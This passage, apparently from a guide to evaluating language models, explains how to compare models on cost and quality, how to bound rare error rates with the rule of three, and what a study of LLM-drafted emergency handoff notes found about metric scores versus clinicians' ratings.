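When comparing several models, a buyer can treat price as a second score. A model is dominated if another is at least as good and at least as cheap, and is either better or cheaper. The models that aren't dominated form the Pareto front. Arawjo's *evalstats* resamples quality and cost together and labels each model as on the front, dominated or ambiguous. A buyer can discard the dominated models and use their own break-even gain to compare the rest. The winner's score will still tend to be too high, so a final check needs new documents.

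### What an average hides

A serious error may hardly affect a score. If a 100-word letter gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg and every other word matches the reference, its ROUGE-1 is 0.99. One such letter in 100 lowers the average by 0.0001, which is too little to detect from any reasonable confidence interval for ROUGE.

An average score can also underrate a strong model that makes rare but serious errors. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found this in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, although average scores still ranked models more reliably overall than pairwise comparisons did. Such a model may be a good choice if an editor reads every text, because an occasional unusable draft is then a minor nuisance, but the same draft could be dangerous if nobody checks it.

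Models used as judges may miss these errors as well. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize 30 health records. Experts found nine hallucinations (statements the record didn't support), and the two judge models found only two. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 6% to 55%, but even 55% is too low for a safety check. The best model also depended on the criterion. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote more relevant and complete summaries than a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but Gemma did better on grammar and terminology.

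A model's lead on one type of document can cancel its deficit on another when scores are averaged. In the next example, a test set has 160 routine letters and 40 complex ones. The score differences between models A and B on individual letters have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group. On average, A leads by 0.04 on routine letters and trails by 0.10 on complex ones.

| Mix of letters | A's average lead | 95% interval |
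|---|---|---|
| 80% routine, as in the test set | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.033 |
| 50% routine, as in the buyer's work | −0.030 | −0.056 to −0.004 |

The hospital can compute the second row by weighting each type's average by its share w of the real work. The standard error is √(Σ w²s²/n), where s and n are the standard deviation and sample size for each type. If the hospital can tell the types apart beforehand, it could also use A for routine letters and B for complex ones.

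Reweighting helps only if the test set contains every type of input that matters. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population. A buyer needs the wider measure, but even that covers only questions like those in the benchmark. A small test on the buyer's own documents may therefore be more useful than a very precise public score.

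### What zero errors can show

Suppose reviewers check 100 letters and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the letters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 2.95%. For n documents, the upper 95% bound is approximately

3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

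| Documents checked, no errors found | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Possible errors in 50,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The true number could be zero, but 100 clean letters are not enough to show it.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 50 of 300 clean letters concern children, the bound for children's letters is 6%, not 1%. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If a checker catches only two in nine errors, finding none in 100 letters is compatible with a true error rate of about 13%.

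### The emergency handoff notes

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far metric scores can differ from clinicians' judgments. When emergency physicians admit a patient, they write a handoff note for the doctors who take over. The researchers built a system to draft these notes at an 840-bed hospital in New York, using the records of 1,600 patients admitted between April and September 2023, 1,500 for training and 100 for testing.

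Fixed rules copied laboratory results, medications and similar data into the note. One language model, RoBERTa, picked out relevant sentences from the record, and another, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, wrote the summary. The existing notes varied in quality, so the team, including three emergency physicians, spent about 200 hours improving the data. The team used the improved notes as training examples and as references for the metrics.

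The system scored far higher than the physicians' original notes on every metric:

| Metric | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.876 | 0.827 |

The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but chance does not plausibly explain the ROUGE-2 gap. On 100 notes, a gap of 0.234 would be significant in a paired t-test even if the note-by-note differences varied as much as mathematically possible.

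The same three physicians then rated both notes for 50 of the test patients on scales from 1 to 5. They rated how useful each note would be as a draft for a physician to edit, and how safe it would be if it went out unedited.

| Rating | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
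| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The physicians' notes scored higher on every rating. Unpaired intervals for their lead, calculated from the published standard deviations, are about 0.01 to 0.63 for usefulness and 0.15 to 0.73 for safety. Hartman and colleagues aimed to assess non-inferiority but gave no numerical margin. With a margin of half a point for safety, the result would have been inconclusive.

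The model probably scored higher on the metrics because it had learned to write like the references. Physicians had written their notes under time pressure, before anyone edited the references. Hartman and colleagues add that the metrics rewarded detail and penalized the shortcuts and jargon physicians use. They also cite cut-offs for judging a summary close to its reference, such as a ROUGE-2 score above 0.2. A buyer who applied these cut-offs would have rejected the notes the clinicians preferred.

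No rating was life-threatening. But missing information was rated one step below that in 13 of 150 cases, and faulty logic in 11, compared with none for the physicians' notes. Because the 150 ratings cover only 50 notes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% for life-threatening errors rather than 2%. The hospital admits about 21,000 emergency patients a year, so up to about 1,200 notes a year could contain such an error. The same bound applies to the physicians' notes, which also had none in 50.

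Llama 2 is an old model, so these ratings are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The reference problem still applies to any system trained on notes like those used to score it. Hartman and colleagues planned to have physicians review and edit every generated note, which was the right choice given the safety ratings.

### Official guidance and a results line

Official guidance now recommends reporting much of the information a buyer needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is a draft guide meant partly to inform purchasing decisions. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. It recommends reporting uncertainty, running several trials per item and testing under conditions close to real use.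 It also suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It does not cover how to interpret results, so buyers still have to set their own threshold and decision rule.

The network also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of documents and computing the final result on another, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final set. With 100 documents, a final set of 25 would make the interval about twice as wide as one based on all 100. The network notes that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. A small buyer could adjust its prompts on 20 documents and keep 80 for the comparison.

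A report of a comparison should state the smallest worthwhile difference alongside the result, and a separate record should list the model versions, provider, prompts and settings. For the hospital's inconclusive comparison, the results line could read:

> The more expensive model's mean ROUGE-L F1 was 0.010 higher than the cheaper model's (95% CI −0.020 to 0.040; paired t-test, p = 0.51). The smallest worthwhile difference was 0.03. The test used 100 discharge letters from 100 patients. Each model generated 3 outputs per letter, and their scores were averaged before testing. Scores were computed with rouge-score 0.1.2 with stemming on. This was the only comparison, and it was planned in advance.
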